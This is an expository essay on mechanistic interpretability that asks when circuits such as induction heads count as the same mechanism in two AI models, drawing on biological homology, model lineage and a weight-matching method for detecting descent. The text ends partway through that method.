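# Homology, architecture and behaviour as criteria for shared mechanisms in AI systems

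## What it means for two AI systems to share a mechanism

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by finding the internal parts responsible and working out how they act together. Each finding is about one model, such as a report that certain parts of a particular language model do a certain job. Whether another model does the job in the same way is a separate question, and there are different grounds for answering it: the two models may descend from a common ancestor, have the same design, or simply behave alike. These grounds can lead to different answers, and Trott (2025) points out in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that the field has no agreed principles for choosing among them. It is also unclear what researchers mean when they call mechanisms in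 two models "the same".

### Networks, training and attention

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. A large language model has billions of them. The calculation runs through a series of layers, each of which transforms what the earlier ones have produced. Before training, developers fix the network's architecture, which consists of the number of layers, the kinds of component and the connections between them. Training then adjusts the weights step by step until the network's predictions fit a body of data. A language model is trained on text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), to predict the next token.

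The weights start out random. A number called the seed fixes the random choices of a training run, so two runs with the same architecture and data but different seeds yield two independently trained models. Developers sometimes save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, which let researchers follow a component as it develops. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further, usually on a smaller and more specific set of data, and leaves most of the weights close to their previous values.

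Most of today's language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes each token as having its own running list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds its results to. Information moves from one token to another through attention heads, of which each layer has several. For each token, a head assigns a weighting to that token and to each one before it. A head "attends to" the tokens with high weightings, which means only that it copies information from them into the current token's stream.

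### Mechanisms and circuits

Philosophers of science generally use "mechanism" to mean a set of entities and activities organised to produce or maintain some phenomenon. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, take interpretability researchers to be looking for explanations of that sort. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, focus on the organisation that emerges during training, as distinct from the architecture that programmers specified beforehand. For example, the attention heads in a layer are interchangeable before training, but afterwards one of them may have a job that no programmer assigned to it.

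A circuit is a mechanism in a neural network, described as a set of components and the connections between them. This use of the term goes back to *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), a study of image classifiers. There, the components were "features", typically single neurons that respond to some property of the image, and the connections were the weights between them. In the network InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle. Each of these neurons receives strong positive weights from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer, and the weights lie along the shape of the curve. To test this interpretation, they set all the weights of such a circuit by hand, using only their understanding of it, and got neurons that closely mimicked the originals.

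In language models, the components of a circuit are often attention heads. To find a circuit, researchers usually record which heads are active, and how, on inputs that call for the behaviour, then form a hypothesis about what each head contributes. They test it by ablating a head (removing it from the calculation) or patching it (replacing its activity with activity recorded on another input) and seeing how the output changes. This test matters because recording activity alone can mislead. If a head always attends to the preceding token, that pattern may suggest a role for it, but does not establish what the rest of the network uses it for.

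Even within one model, it can be unclear what counts as a part. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that single heads, like single neurons, can play several unrelated roles, so the obvious parts of a network may be the wrong ones to list. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one correct decomposition; the best one may depend on whether the aim is, say, to control outputs or to detect deception. If they are right, the claim that two models have the same parts is incomplete without an account of how the models were divided.

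### The induction circuit

The best-known circuit in language models is small enough to follow by hand. It consists of two attention heads in different layers. In the string A B C A, where each letter stands for a token, B is a reasonable guess for the next token because it followed A earlier, and the two heads together can produce that guess.

The previous-token head sits in the earlier layer. At every position, it attends to the preceding token and copies information about it forward, so the position that holds B also carries a record that the token before it was A. The induction head sits in a later layer. At the final A, it attends strongly to any position whose record matches the current token. B's position has such a record, so the head copies B, which raises the probability of B as the next token. On the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the same two heads favour the continuation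 "sat on the mat", one token at a time.

Induction heads need at least two layers in a standard transformer. A head computes the attention between two positions from the information those positions hold when they reach its layer. In the first layer, B's position holds no information about the token before it, so a head in an earlier layer than the induction head has to put it there. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in transformers with two attention layers but not in transformers with one.

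Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, extended the study of the circuit to larger models. They studied in-context learning, in which a language model predicts later parts of a text better by drawing on earlier parts. They measured it as the difference in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token, across 34 transformers and many points in training. In models with more than one layer, the measure jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a logarithmic unit of error) somewhere between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and induction heads formed in the same window. This timing is only a correlation, but ablation gave stronger evidence in small models built from attention layers alone, where removing the induction heads took away almost all of the in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models,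 and they rated the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in those models as correlational.

The meaning of "induction head" also changed with the move to large models. In the two-layer models it referred to an arrangement that researchers had read off the weights. That reading becomes much harder as models grow, so Olsson and colleagues switched to a test of what a head does. They fed the model a sequence of random tokens and then repeated it. A head counted as an induction head if, during the repeat, it attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time and made that token more likely. This is a good test because random tokens rule out a memorised table of common word pairs. But passing it does not show that a head works by way of a previous-token head, as in the small models. Olsson and colleagues argued for that further hypothesis separately.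 Some of the heads that pass also do much more than copy. One of them, in the seventh layer of a 40-layer model, matches words across English, French and German.

In another experiment, they altered the architecture so that each head could mix a token's key, the vector attention uses to find that token, with the key of the token before it. One-layer transformers, which otherwise acquire very little in-context learning, then acquired it. Such a model can in principle continue A B C A with B by matching on the preceding token, as the two-head circuit does, but it needs no previous-token head, because the altered architecture supplies the information that head would provide. More measurement would not settle whether this model has the induction circuit, because the answer depends on what two circuits must have in common to count as the same.

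### Why "layer 3, head 1" names nothing in another model

Suppose a researcher finds the induction circuit in a model and records that the previous-token head is layer 2, head 3, and the induction head is layer 3, head 1. This description is exact for that model, but it is almost no help in finding the circuit in any other model, even one with the same architecture and training data.

This is because a layer runs its heads in parallel and adds up their outputs. Elhage and colleagues show that if the heads produce results r₁, r₂, r₃, …, and each has its own output matrix W₁, W₂, W₃, …, then the layer contributes W₁r₁ + W₂r₂ + W₃r₃ + … to the residual stream. The order of terms doesn't affect a sum, so swapping heads 1 and 4, with all their weights, leaves the network's computation unchanged. The head numbers are just storage labels, and nothing in the design favours head 1 for any particular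 job. Which head ends up doing a job depends on chance details of the training run.

Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, illustrates this with a story about peer review. A researcher studies Pythia-14M, a very small open model with six layers of four attention heads each, and reports two "noun phrase heads", which link adjectives to their nouns, at layer 4, heads 1 and 2. A reviewer then asks what the result implies for a Pythia-14M trained from a different seed, and taken literally, it implies nothing about that model.

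The layer number is less arbitrary than the head number, because layers run in sequence and an induction head has to be in a later layer than the head that feeds it. But the same kind of head can still appear in different layers in different models. When Trott looked for previous-token heads in nine versions of Pythia-14M that differed only in their random seeds, the heads tended to appear in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others.

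Comparing the weights one by one does not help either. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. Two networks can therefore have entirely different weights and carry out the same calculation. So any claim that two models share a circuit has to describe the circuit more abstractly than by its location or raw weights. Trott proposes five ways in which circuits might correspond, with function as the minimum.

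### Describing one model or generalising over many

How much this matters depends on what the research is for. Trott borrows the term "idiographic" from psychology for research that describes an individual case, where a list of heads in one model may be enough. Research that looks for generalisations is "nomothetic", and the model under study is then a sample from a wider population. Trott defines a "model instance" by its architecture, initial parameters and training data. Many instances are possible under this definition, and it is unclear which of them a given finding covers. The existing models are also not a random sample, because companies and laboratories built them for their own purposes.

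Most interpretability researchers have wanted the generalisations. Olah and colleagues stated this hope as a claim they called universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They described the claim as speculative and their evidence as anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors and another type of low-level feature in several image networks with different architectures (including AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network), and in networks trained on a different set of images. They explained that better evidence would require properly identifying features in several models, over several layers, and then showing that the same pattern of weights connects them in each. Finding neurons in two networks that respond to the same images is not enough, because a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies will often fire together without being the same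 feature.

Olah and colleagues wrote that if universality held in its strongest form, researchers could draw up a "periodic table of visual features" and recognise its entries in model after model. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a handful of socially important models and hope that these stopped changing every year. Olah and colleagues also allowed for cases in between, where some lessons carry over from one model to another and researchers have to learn others afresh.

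Five years later, Sharkey and colleagues still considered the question open. They observed that the vast majority of mechanistic work had dealt with three families of models, namely convolutional image networks, BERT-based text models and GPT-based text models. Much of the detailed work uses small models with public weights, such as GPT-2 or the Pythia suite, because researchers can inspect them, ablate them freely and, with Pythia, compare seeds and checkpoints. The models that people most want to understand are larger, and many are closed to outsiders. Sharkey and colleagues describe one hope for the field, which is to be able to say that a model contains no mechanism that would make it deliberately misbehave. If that assurance were carried over from a small model to a large one, it would be no stronger than the reason for thinking that the two work alike.

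Trott argues that researchers would still need terms for saying which circuits match, even if software could find the circuits in each new model and nobody had to extrapolate from one model to another. That seems right. Automation also would not help with closed models, because outside researchers cannot inspect their internals.

This report compares three criteria for whether two models share a mechanism. The first is common origin, which biologists call homology, meaning that both models inherited the mechanism from the same earlier model. Two fine-tuned copies of one model, for example, might each keep its induction circuit. The second is architecture, meaning that the two models have the same design. Under this criterion, an induction circuit in one transformer is grounds for expecting one in another transformer of the same design. The third is behaviour, meaning that the models' outputs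 agree on the same inputs or tasks, for instance if both continue A B C A with B.

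## Homology in biology and its philosophy

The first of the three criteria, common origin, comes from comparative anatomy, where it is known as homology. Anatomists were matching the parts of different animals well before they had a theory of evolution to explain the matches. In 1555 the French naturalist Pierre Belon systematically compared the skeletons of birds and humans. In the early nineteenth century Étienne Geoffroy Saint-Hilaire argued that anatomists should identify a part by its position and its connections to other parts. Brigandt's *Bodily parts in the structure function dialectic* traces his dispute with Georges Cuvier to a disagreement over whether structure determines function or the reverse.

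The classic definition of homology comes from the English anatomist Richard Owen, who in 1843 defined a homologue as "the same organ in different animals under every variety of form ...". The usual example is the mammalian forelimb, which humans use to reach, cats to walk, whales to swim and bats to fly. Its shape differs in each, but Owen considered it the same organ. He used "analogue" for a part that does the same job as a part in another animal without being the same organ. As Murphy (2012) recounts in *Cognitive Homology*, Owen thought that homologous organs were the same because they all embodied an ideal archetype.

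Darwin replaced the archetype with an ancestor. He described homologous organs as "modifications of one and the same ancestral organ" (quoted in Ereshefsky 2012, *Homology thinking*). Most biologists now call structures in two species homologous if both derive from a single structure in a common ancestor.

In convergence, by contrast, similar traits evolve independently. Insects and birds both have wings, but they did not inherit them from a winged common ancestor. Their wings are alike because any animal must meet similar physical requirements to fly. Biologists also call such similarities analogies or homoplasies.

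Homologous parts can differ a great deal because homology concerns the part, not its condition. Biologists call the part a character and its variable properties character states. The human eye is a character, for instance, and brown and blue are two of its states. Murphy adds that homology is a relation of identity and therefore transitive, so if A is homologous to B, and B to C, then A is homologous to C. Similarity is not transitive, since A may closely resemble B, and B may closely resemble C, while A and C have little in common, as one would expect at the two ends of a long line of descent.

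### How anatomists recognise homologues

Biologists cannot observe a bone's ancestry directly. They infer it from fossils or from comparisons of anatomy and genes, as Krickel and Goddu note in *Cognitive Ontology in Terms of Cognitive Homology*. For anatomy, they have three working tests, usually credited to the German zoologist Adolf Remane, who published them in 1952.

The test of relative position is whether two parts occupy the same place among their neighbours. Mosquitoes, for example, have a pair of small club-shaped organs that help them balance in flight and look nothing like wings, but sit where a butterfly has its hind wings. The test of detailed structure is whether the parts agree in many particulars. The reasoning behind this test, given in *Understanding developmental system drift* (McColgan and DiFrisco, 2024), is that complex similarities are unlikely to have evolved twice.

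The remaining test looks for intermediate forms that link two parts whose position and structure no longer match. Two of the small bones in the human middle ear, the malleus and the incus, are homologous to bones in the jaw of a lizard. Comparing only the adult animals would give little reason to think so, but in the embryo the ear bones develop from the same structures that form the lizard's jaw bones, and fossils of the mammals' lizard-like ancestors show intermediate stages.

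These tests are evidence of homology, but they can mislead in both directions. Octopuses and vertebrates both have eyes with a lens and a retina, although these eyes evolved separately, while the jaw and ear bones are homologous but look quite different. If homology simply meant agreement in position and structure, the tests could not be wrong in either case, and saying that two limbs have matching bones because they are homologous would explain nothing. Günter Wagner, a leading proponent of developmental accounts of homology, wrote in a passage quoted by Ereshefsky that the sameness in question is historical continuity through inheritance, not similarity "as such".

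### Wings, forelimbs and levels

Whether a bat's wing is homologous to a bird's depends on what one is comparing. The two are homologous as forelimbs but convergent as wings. Wings evolved three separate times among the vertebrates, in pterosaurs, birds and bats. All three groups descend from an early four-limbed animal that had forelimbs but no wings.

Their construction fits this history, since the three groups' wings use different parts of the same inherited limb. Ereshefsky describes a bird's wing as developing along the entire limb, and a pterosaur's as a membrane attached to one very long digit. A bat's wing stretches across several digits and back to the hind limb.

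The distinction also helps with an example from Krickel and Goddu, who present the dolphin's flipper and the shark's fin as a case of convergence. Elsewhere in the same chapter, they describe a single developmental mechanism behind the paired fins and limbs of jawed vertebrates, which include sharks. If they mean the shark's pectoral fin, it is homologous to the flipper as a paired appendage, and the two are convergent only in their streamlined shape. This argument does not apply to the unpaired fin on the shark's back.

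A claim of homology therefore has to specify the level as well as the part, because a part can be homologous while the processes that build it are not. In most four-limbed vertebrates, the digits of the embryo separate when the cells between them die. In newts and salamanders, they separate because some regions grow faster than others. Brian Hall, whose account Ereshefsky follows, still regards the digits as homologous and thinks cell death is the older process. McColgan and DiFrisco give a similar case from insects, whose body segments correspond across species even though some species form them one after another and others form them all at once.

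Researchers disagree about how often homology at one level occurs without homology at another. The neuroanatomists Georg Striedter and Glenn Northcutt concluded from cases like these that biologists should assess genes, embryos and adult organs separately. *Field Homology in the Brain of Vertebrates* replies that if change had disrupted the inherited correspondences at every stage, biologists would hardly be able to recognise the same body plan across millions of years. That is a fair point about what usually happens, and it makes homology at one level some evidence of homology at the next, but the newts show that the inference can fail. Position and composition can also diverge, and *Rebuilding ships while at sea* (2023) argues for distinguishing them because otherwise one cannot properly describe how a structure with several levels has changed.

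### Deep homology

In the opposite pattern, the genes are homologous and the organs are not. Neil Shubin, Cliff Tabin and Sean Carroll introduced the term "deep homology" in 1997 for cases where old, shared genetic machinery underlies structures that arose separately. The best-known example is Pax6, a gene that helps control eye development in both mammals and insects. Both inherited it from a common ancestor that probably had nothing more than a type of light-sensing cell, and their eyes then evolved separately. A mammal's eye has a single lens, while an insect's is a compound of many small units.

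Evolution often reuses a gene in a new place, which biologists call co-option. The gene Distal-less takes part in the development of butterfly eyespots, starfish tube feet and the limbs of four-limbed vertebrates. Yet, as *Using Genetic Networks and Homology to Understand the Evolution of Phenotypic Traits* points out, nobody would suggest that an eyespot is homologous to a leg. A shared component is therefore weak evidence that two larger structures are homologous.

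Some biologists find the term "deep homology" too loose. Robert Scotland objected in 2010 that it could cover almost any way in which homology varies between levels, including cases as different as beetle horns and vertebrate eyes. In *Reframing research on evolutionary novelty and co-option*, DiFrisco, Wagner and Love (2023) want researchers to go beyond appeals to deep homology and test experimentally whether a new structure reuses the mechanism that gives an older part its identity. They apply this approach to beetle horns and to the "helmets" of treehoppers, which are large outgrowths on the insects' backs.

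### What keeps a part the same

Philosophers and biologists disagree about what this identity consists in. On descent-based accounts, it is common evolutionary origin. Among proponents of these accounts, evolutionary taxonomists follow a character through its successive states, while cladists, who classify organisms strictly by branches of the evolutionary tree, use homologues mainly as evidence of which species belong together. Wagner has written that "the homology concept can be applied to anything that forms a lineage", which could include things other than organisms, such as AI models trained from earlier models.

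Krickel and Goddu collect several objections to accounts that rely on descent alone. First, each embryo builds its own limbs, so no continuous limb runs from ancestor to descendant. Second, common ancestry between species does not obviously account for serial homologues, which are repeated parts within a single body, such as the fore and hind legs of a horse or the bristles of a fly. Third, if we know only that a fin and an arm have a common origin, it is unclear what has stayed the same through all the changes in between.

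Developmental accounts try to fill this gap. In the early version that Wagner defended in 1989, two parts are homologous if the same developmental causes produce them. This definition covers the bristles of a fly, but it does not easily cover the digits of newts, which form by a different process from those of other vertebrates. According to Ereshefsky, Wagner later allowed the developmental unit behind a part to stay the same while its components changed, provided that its instances were historically continuous. This brought his account closer to those based on descent. Some defenders of descent have also moved towards the developmental view by suggesting that serial homologues go back to one ancestral mechanism that was later duplicated within the body. Ereshefsky thinks the evidence supports this suggestion but is not conclusive.

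The most developed proposal of this combined kind is the character identity mechanism, which James DiFrisco, Alan Love and Wagner introduced in 2020. It separates the mechanisms that determine which part an embryo builds from those that determine details such as the part's colour and shape. In insects, the gene Ultrabithorax belongs to the first kind of mechanism. When experimenters switch it off, the insect grows a forewing in place of a hindwing.

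Krickel and Goddu compare the structure of such a mechanism to the knot of a bow tie. Various upstream processes lead into the knot, and evolution can replace many of them because they are partly redundant. Downstream processes lead out of it and modify the part in ways that differ between species. The mechanism in the middle is necessary and has no backup. In the limb bud of a vertebrate embryo, for instance, groups of signalling cells sustain one another's activity. One group organises the limb from front to back, and another from the shoulder outwards. The result is a basic limb, which later processes can turn into an arm or a flipper. If the central mechanism fails, the embryo lacks the whole part and will probably die without offspring, so natural selection keeps the mechanism stable while the processes on either side vary.

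This account gives a good answer to the question of what stays the same between a fin and an arm. It still depends on descent, because DiFrisco, Love and Wagner require the mechanisms themselves to be homologous, meaning traceable through evolution. It is also an empirical hypothesis that may hold for some parts and not for others. *Spatially and Temporally Distributed Complexity* warns against assuming that each organ has its own regulatory module just because anatomists list it separately. According to *On the hodological criterion for homology*, the identity of a part can also depend on how tissues interact as the embryo grows, so patterns of gene activity cannot settle every case.

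There may be no single definition of homology that suits everyone. Brigandt (2004) argues in *The Role a Concept Plays in Science* that evolutionary biologists, developmental biologists and molecular biologists have different concepts of homology because they use the word to explain different things. In *Character individuation*, DiFrisco (2025) likewise distinguishes functional, descriptive and developmental ways of dividing an organism into characters, and asks which suits which scientific purpose.

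### Explaining a trait by its history

Ereshefsky is less interested in defining homology than in the explanations it makes possible. He uses "homology thinking" to mean explaining a trait's properties by citing its history. The alternative, which he calls an analogy explanation, works like reverse engineering. An example is that wings are rigid because a wing needs a fairly flat surface to produce lift. This explanation applies to the wings of insects, birds and bats, whatever their history.

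But it cannot explain why insects typically have two pairs of wings and bats only one. Ereshefsky, following Carroll, answers that insect wings descend from the gills of ancient water-dwelling crustaceans, which had many appendage segments, whereas bat wings descend from mammalian forelimbs, which come in a single pair. A fuller explanation adds that the genes that suppress appendage growth were duplicated several times in the insects' ancestry, which reduced the number to two pairs. Ereshefsky calls this kind of explanation path-dependent, because the starting point alone would not have been enough to predict the result.

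He also claims that homology explanations are more detailed than the corresponding analogy explanations. Some philosophers have objected that one could study the wing as closely as one likes and reverse-engineer every feature. He replies that wings in general vary more than bird wings do, because they include bird wings and many other kinds. An inference such as "it has hollow bones" is therefore safe for bird wings but not for all wings.

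The reply is sound but narrower than it may seem. It compares a class of homologues with a larger functional class that contains it, and Ereshefsky explicitly claims no more than that. The class of wings doesn't contain the class of vertebrate forelimbs, so the reply doesn't cover that comparison. Knowing that a structure is a wing is more useful for judging whether it can generate lift than knowing that it is a forelimb. Common history supports detailed inferences about what a part consists of and how it develops, but much weaker ones about what it does.

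### Why homologues may work differently

Owen's definition already allows a homologue's function to change, as the forelimb's has. More surprisingly, the mechanism underlying a trait can change even when the trait does not. Biologists call this developmental system drift, and McColgan and DiFrisco review the evidence for it. The term applies only to homologous traits, because it would be unsurprising to find different genes behind a trait that two species evolved independently.

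They describe two ways in which a trait can stay the same while the mechanism that produces it changes. In the first, an ancestor has two mechanisms, either of which is enough to produce the trait. One descendant lineage loses one mechanism without harm, and another loses the other, so both lineages keep the trait but produce it differently. In the second, a gene affects two traits. Selection favours a change in one trait, but the change disturbs the other, and further mutations then spread because they correct the disturbance. The second trait ends up as it began, but with a different genetic basis.

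Ereshefsky compares such cases to the Ship of Theseus, which remains the same ship even after its planks have been replaced one at a time. The zoologist Gavin de Beer thought that the genes controlling a homologous structure might eventually all be replaced. McColgan and DiFrisco think that drift may be pervasive, though its frequency is unknown, and warn that it can mislead researchers who extrapolate from model organisms. Homology therefore establishes that two traits have a common source, but not how much of the original mechanism survives.

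### From parts to activities

Activities are harder to classify as homologous than parts such as bones, wings and genes, because the definition of homology sets function aside. Love (2007), in *Functional Homology and Homology of Function*, accepts that "functional homology" looks like a contradiction, and tries to resolve it with a distinction from the physiology of Darwin's predecessors. "Function" can mean a part's use (what it is for) or its activity (what it does). A cat uses its forelimbs to run and a whale uses its own to swim, but in both animals the muscles contract and pull on bones, and both could have inherited that activity. To judge whether two activities are homologous, Love looks at how each depends on other activities within a larger organisation, much as an anatomist looks at a bone's position and connections.

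Students of animal behaviour had already been making such claims. Most grasshoppers of one family produce a mating song by rubbing their hind legs against their forewings, but one species, *Calliptamus italicus*, rubs its jaws together instead. Striedter and Northcutt argue, in work that Ereshefsky discusses, that the song is homologous throughout the family and that the jaws have taken over from the legs. The song occurs in the same contexts, which could be the result of convergence, but they also have better evidence. When *Calliptamus italicus* sings with its jaws, it still makes the characteristic leg movements, although its legs never touch its wings. The behaviour is therefore homologous even though the parts that produce it are not. The ordinary anatomical vocabulary is not enough for cases like this, and Brown (2013), in *Identifying Behavioral Novelty*, observes that many concepts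 of evolutionary developmental biology are hard to apply to behaviour because biologists designed them for bodies.

The extension to psychology began with the emotions. Paul Griffiths argued in 1997 that psychologists should classify emotions by homology rather than functional role. Murphy reconstructs his reasoning as an argument from causal depth. The wings of insects and birds become less alike the further one looks into their anatomy and development, while a bat's wing and a human arm, which are homologous, continue to match in bones, tissues and developmental mechanisms. A science that looks for the mechanisms behind behaviour should therefore prefer categories based on homology. Developmental system drift weakens the argument without refuting it, because Griffiths needs only the claim that homologues tend to share underlying mechanisms.

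Krickel and Goddu criticise the two main accounts of what makes two cognitive capacities homologous. Claudia García proposed in 2010 that two cognitive systems are homologous if they perform the same function and have a common ancestor. This is too easy to satisfy, since any two organisms have a common ancestor if one goes back far enough. García would have to add that the ancestor already had a version of the system with the same function, which is hard to verify because cognitive functions leave no fossils. Krickel and Goddu allow a possible reply, which is that if an ancestor had the system and both descendants use it in the same way, it would be odd if the ancestor had used it quite differently.

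They think a second problem is more serious. García judges sameness partly by a system's position within a larger system that performs the same function. But to show that the larger systems match, one has to compare their positions in still larger ones, and so on. Without the position requirement, García's remaining tests would be too weak.

Vincent Bergeron (2021) avoids the regress by starting from the brain. He distinguishes a brain structure's uses from its "workings", the basic contribution it makes to all of those uses, and counts cognitive workings as homologous when they belong to homologous brain structures. Krickel and Goddu object that homologous structures may not make the same contribution. Barn owls and chickens share a brainstem region that detects tiny differences in when a sound reaches each ear, and a change in the region's internal organisation lets owls do this more accurately.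 Bergeron could reply that the contribution is the same if described broadly enough, but broad descriptions soon become uninformative. For example, he describes the amygdala, a structure involved in emotion, as a detector of relevance. If this description is stretched to cover the amygdala's role in memory, it also fits many other brain structures.

Krickel and Goddu propose applying the idea of character identity mechanisms to cognition. On their view, two capacities are the same if and only if the same necessary and non-redundant developmental mechanism produces them. For animals that learn, this mechanism includes behaviour and surroundings as well as the brain. Their example is episodic memory, the ability to recall particular events with their time and place. Humans, monkeys and rodents all seem to forget their earliest life, and their young cannot at first move about by themselves.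 Arthur Glenberg and Justin Hayes suggested in 2016 that moving about tunes the hippocampal cells that represent places, and that episodic memory cannot form until these cells are tuned.

As Krickel and Goddu admit, this tuning is probably not enough to produce episodic memory, and other capacities probably need it too. That is awkward for their account, in which the mechanism is supposed to determine the identity of one capacity in particular. Their test is to find the developmental mechanisms in two species and see whether they have a common architecture, and they suggest using it to decide whether human syntax and birdsong are the same capacity. But humans and songbirds probably did not inherit vocal learning from their common ancestor, and similar learning mechanisms could have evolved separately in each lineage. If they did, a match in architecture would be another case of convergence.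 Ruling that out would require tracing the mechanism back to a common ancestor.

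## The case for common origin

The palaeontologist Colin Patterson wrote that "all useful comparisons in biology depend on the relation of homology" (quoted in Ereshefsky). A parallel view about AI would be that researchers can most safely call a mechanism the same in two models when both inherited it from one trained ancestor. Nobody appears to have defended this view in full, so the case for it has to combine the philosophy of biology with research on how AI models descend from one another.

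Kist's *Measuring Neural Network Similarity* (2026), an opinion article that two reviewers approved with reservations, comes closest to a published statement of this view. Kist classes ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, two image networks with the same basic design but different numbers of layers, as homologues. Convolutional networks and vision transformers, which classify images using quite different designs, are classed as a case of convergence. Kist calls these analogies "conceptual rather than literal", since networks do not evolve through inheritance as species do. Homology in this usage means a shared design, so two networks can be homologous without sharing any trained weights. The view considered in this section is more literal and concerns the weights themselves.

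### Copied weights

Many language models inherit circuits from an earlier model. A fine-tuned model starts from a copy of its base model's weights, so it has all of the base's circuits before its own training begins. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) contrasts brains with conventional artificial networks, which it describes as lacking "true inheritance mechanisms and developmental constraints". That description is right for a network trained from random weights, but it overlooks the inheritance in fine-tuned models.

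A fine-tuned model starts with an exact copy of its base model's induction circuit, and training then changes that copy step by step. This is a closer connection than any between animals. The objection that no continuous limb runs from ancestor to descendant does not apply here, because the fine-tuned model does not have to rebuild the circuit.

Copying also makes it easier to match components by name. The label "layer 3, head 1" does not identify a corresponding head in an independently trained model, but in a fine-tune it refers to the copy of a particular head in the base model. Zhang and Goldstein (2026) explain in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* why further training is unlikely to rearrange the copy. Rotating the whole residual stream does not affect a model's outputs, so it does not affect the training error either. Training adjusts weights in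 directions that reduce the error, and none of these lies along such a rotation, so the network keeps its original orientation. The argument is exact only under idealised conditions, which AdamW, a common training algorithm, does not quite meet. In practice, Zhang and Goldstein could still align related models after trillions of tokens of additional training.

Ancestry also supports conclusions about parts nobody has examined. Levy and Currie, in *Model Organisms are not (Theoretical) Models*, compare several ways of generalising from one species to others. A biologist who finds a mechanism in fruit flies can look for it in another species, but then the fly is only a guide to what to look for. Biologists can also rely on known similarities. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out how nerve cells fire by studying the giant axon of a squid. They suggested that the mechanism might be general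 because changes in sodium and potassium had similar effects in many other tissues, including those of frogs and crustaceans. A biologist who infers from ancestry assumes that related species have kept the feature from their common ancestor, and so doesn't need such a list of similarities.

Levy and Currie regard inference from common origin as unique, or nearly unique, to biology. Fine-tuned models look like an exception, and in one respect the inference is safer for them, since developers often record which model they started from. Inferring a shared mechanism from common origin requires assuming only that later training has left the mechanism in place. Inferring it from architecture requires assuming that the design leads to one mechanism rather than another, and inferring it from behaviour requires assuming that the same outputs have the same cause.

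The inference also extends to details that serve no purpose. Two independently trained models may both acquire induction heads because copying earlier text is useful. There is much less reason to expect those heads to share unrelated functions or quirks on unusual inputs. A base model and its fine-tune would probably share these too, because the fine-tune starts from the base model's weights.

### Which models are related

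AI models can be related in ways that have no close parallel among animals. The table sorts the main cases by whether the models share a trained ancestor. If one model descends from the other, the earlier model counts as the shared ancestor.

| Relation | Common trained ancestor? |
|---|---|
| A base model and its fine-tune | Yes, the base |
| Two fine-tunes of one base | Yes, the base |
| A merge and either of its parents | Yes, that parent |
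| A student trained on a teacher's outputs | Only if the two already descend from one model |
| Two models with the same design but different seeds | No |
| Two models with the same seed but different training data | No, only the same random starting weights |

Developers also prune models, removing some of their parts, and "upcycle" them, using a small model's weights to start a larger one. The resulting models still descend from the originals, but their parts are harder to match with the originals' parts.

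Merging combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging them. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg compare it to sexual reproduction in their study of model families. If both parents are fine-tunes of the same base model, the merged model also descends from that base, and a circuit that both parents kept from it has a good chance of surviving. A circuit that only one parent acquired is less likely to survive, because averaging mixes its weights with the other parent's weights, which do something else. Knowing a merged model's parents is therefore not enough to tell where a particular mechanism came from.

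Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs, which passes on behaviour without copying weights. If the student starts from its own random weights, it develops a mechanism for producing those outputs during training rather than inheriting the teacher's, though the two mechanisms may turn out to be the same.

### Whether a recipe can be an ancestor

The case of two seeds is harder to decide than the table suggests. Animals do not inherit limbs either; each embryo grows its own from inherited instructions. A training recipe, meaning the architecture, data and training procedure, could play a similar role. Developers pass recipes on with small changes, and successive models trained with them develop induction heads. Developmental accounts of homology identify a part by the process that produces it, so a defender might call these heads homologous.

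However, the heads may have converged on a similar form because they do the same task. If an induction circuit is a good way to predict text that repeats itself, any recipe that permits the circuit will tend to produce it, whether or not the recipes have a common source. In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), which he called a rough and speculative note, Chris Olah compared the features and circuits that recur across models to echolocation, which bats and dolphins evolved independently. He added that a recurring circuit is a more specific similarity than a recurring ability, and is perhaps closest to the same mutation arising several times.

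Two models trained from the same recipe may well have similar mechanisms, but neither the recipe nor the random initial weights contain an induction circuit. The closest biological idea is deep homology, in which inherited machinery underlies structures that arose separately. A shared recipe is a reason to expect similar circuits, so it belongs with the argument from architecture. Calling the recipe an ancestor would remove the distinction between inheriting a circuit and developing one independently.

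Zhang and Goldstein define homology slightly differently. They count two models as homologous if they started from the same random weights, even if all their training was separate, but not if they started from different random weights, however much training data they share. This rule is sensible for tracing weights but too generous for identifying shared mechanisms, because random weights contain no mechanisms for the models to inherit.

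### Detecting descent from weights

Developers do not always disclose what they built on, and someone who has copied a model may try to hide it. Comparing two models' weights one by one can miss a common origin, because the weights can be reordered or rotated without changing the model's outputs. Zhang and Goldstein's method recovers the rearrangement and then calculates how likely such a close match would be by chance.

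The method starts with the embedding matrix, a table that gives each token in the vocabulary its initial list of numbers. It has one row per token and one column for each of the n channels of the residual stream. The matrix is E in model A and E′ in model B. If B were a copy of A with only its internals rotated, then E′ = EUᵀ, where U is an orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection). Further training would add a disturbance N, giving E′ = EUᵀ + N.

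To estimate U, Zhang and Goldstein keep only the embedding rows for tokens in both vocabularies and compute M = E′ᵀE, an n-by-n matrix that measures how closely each channel of B matches each channel of A. Their estimate is the orthogonal part of M, Ũ = M(MᵀM)^(−1/2), which is the rotation that brings A's embeddings closest to B's.

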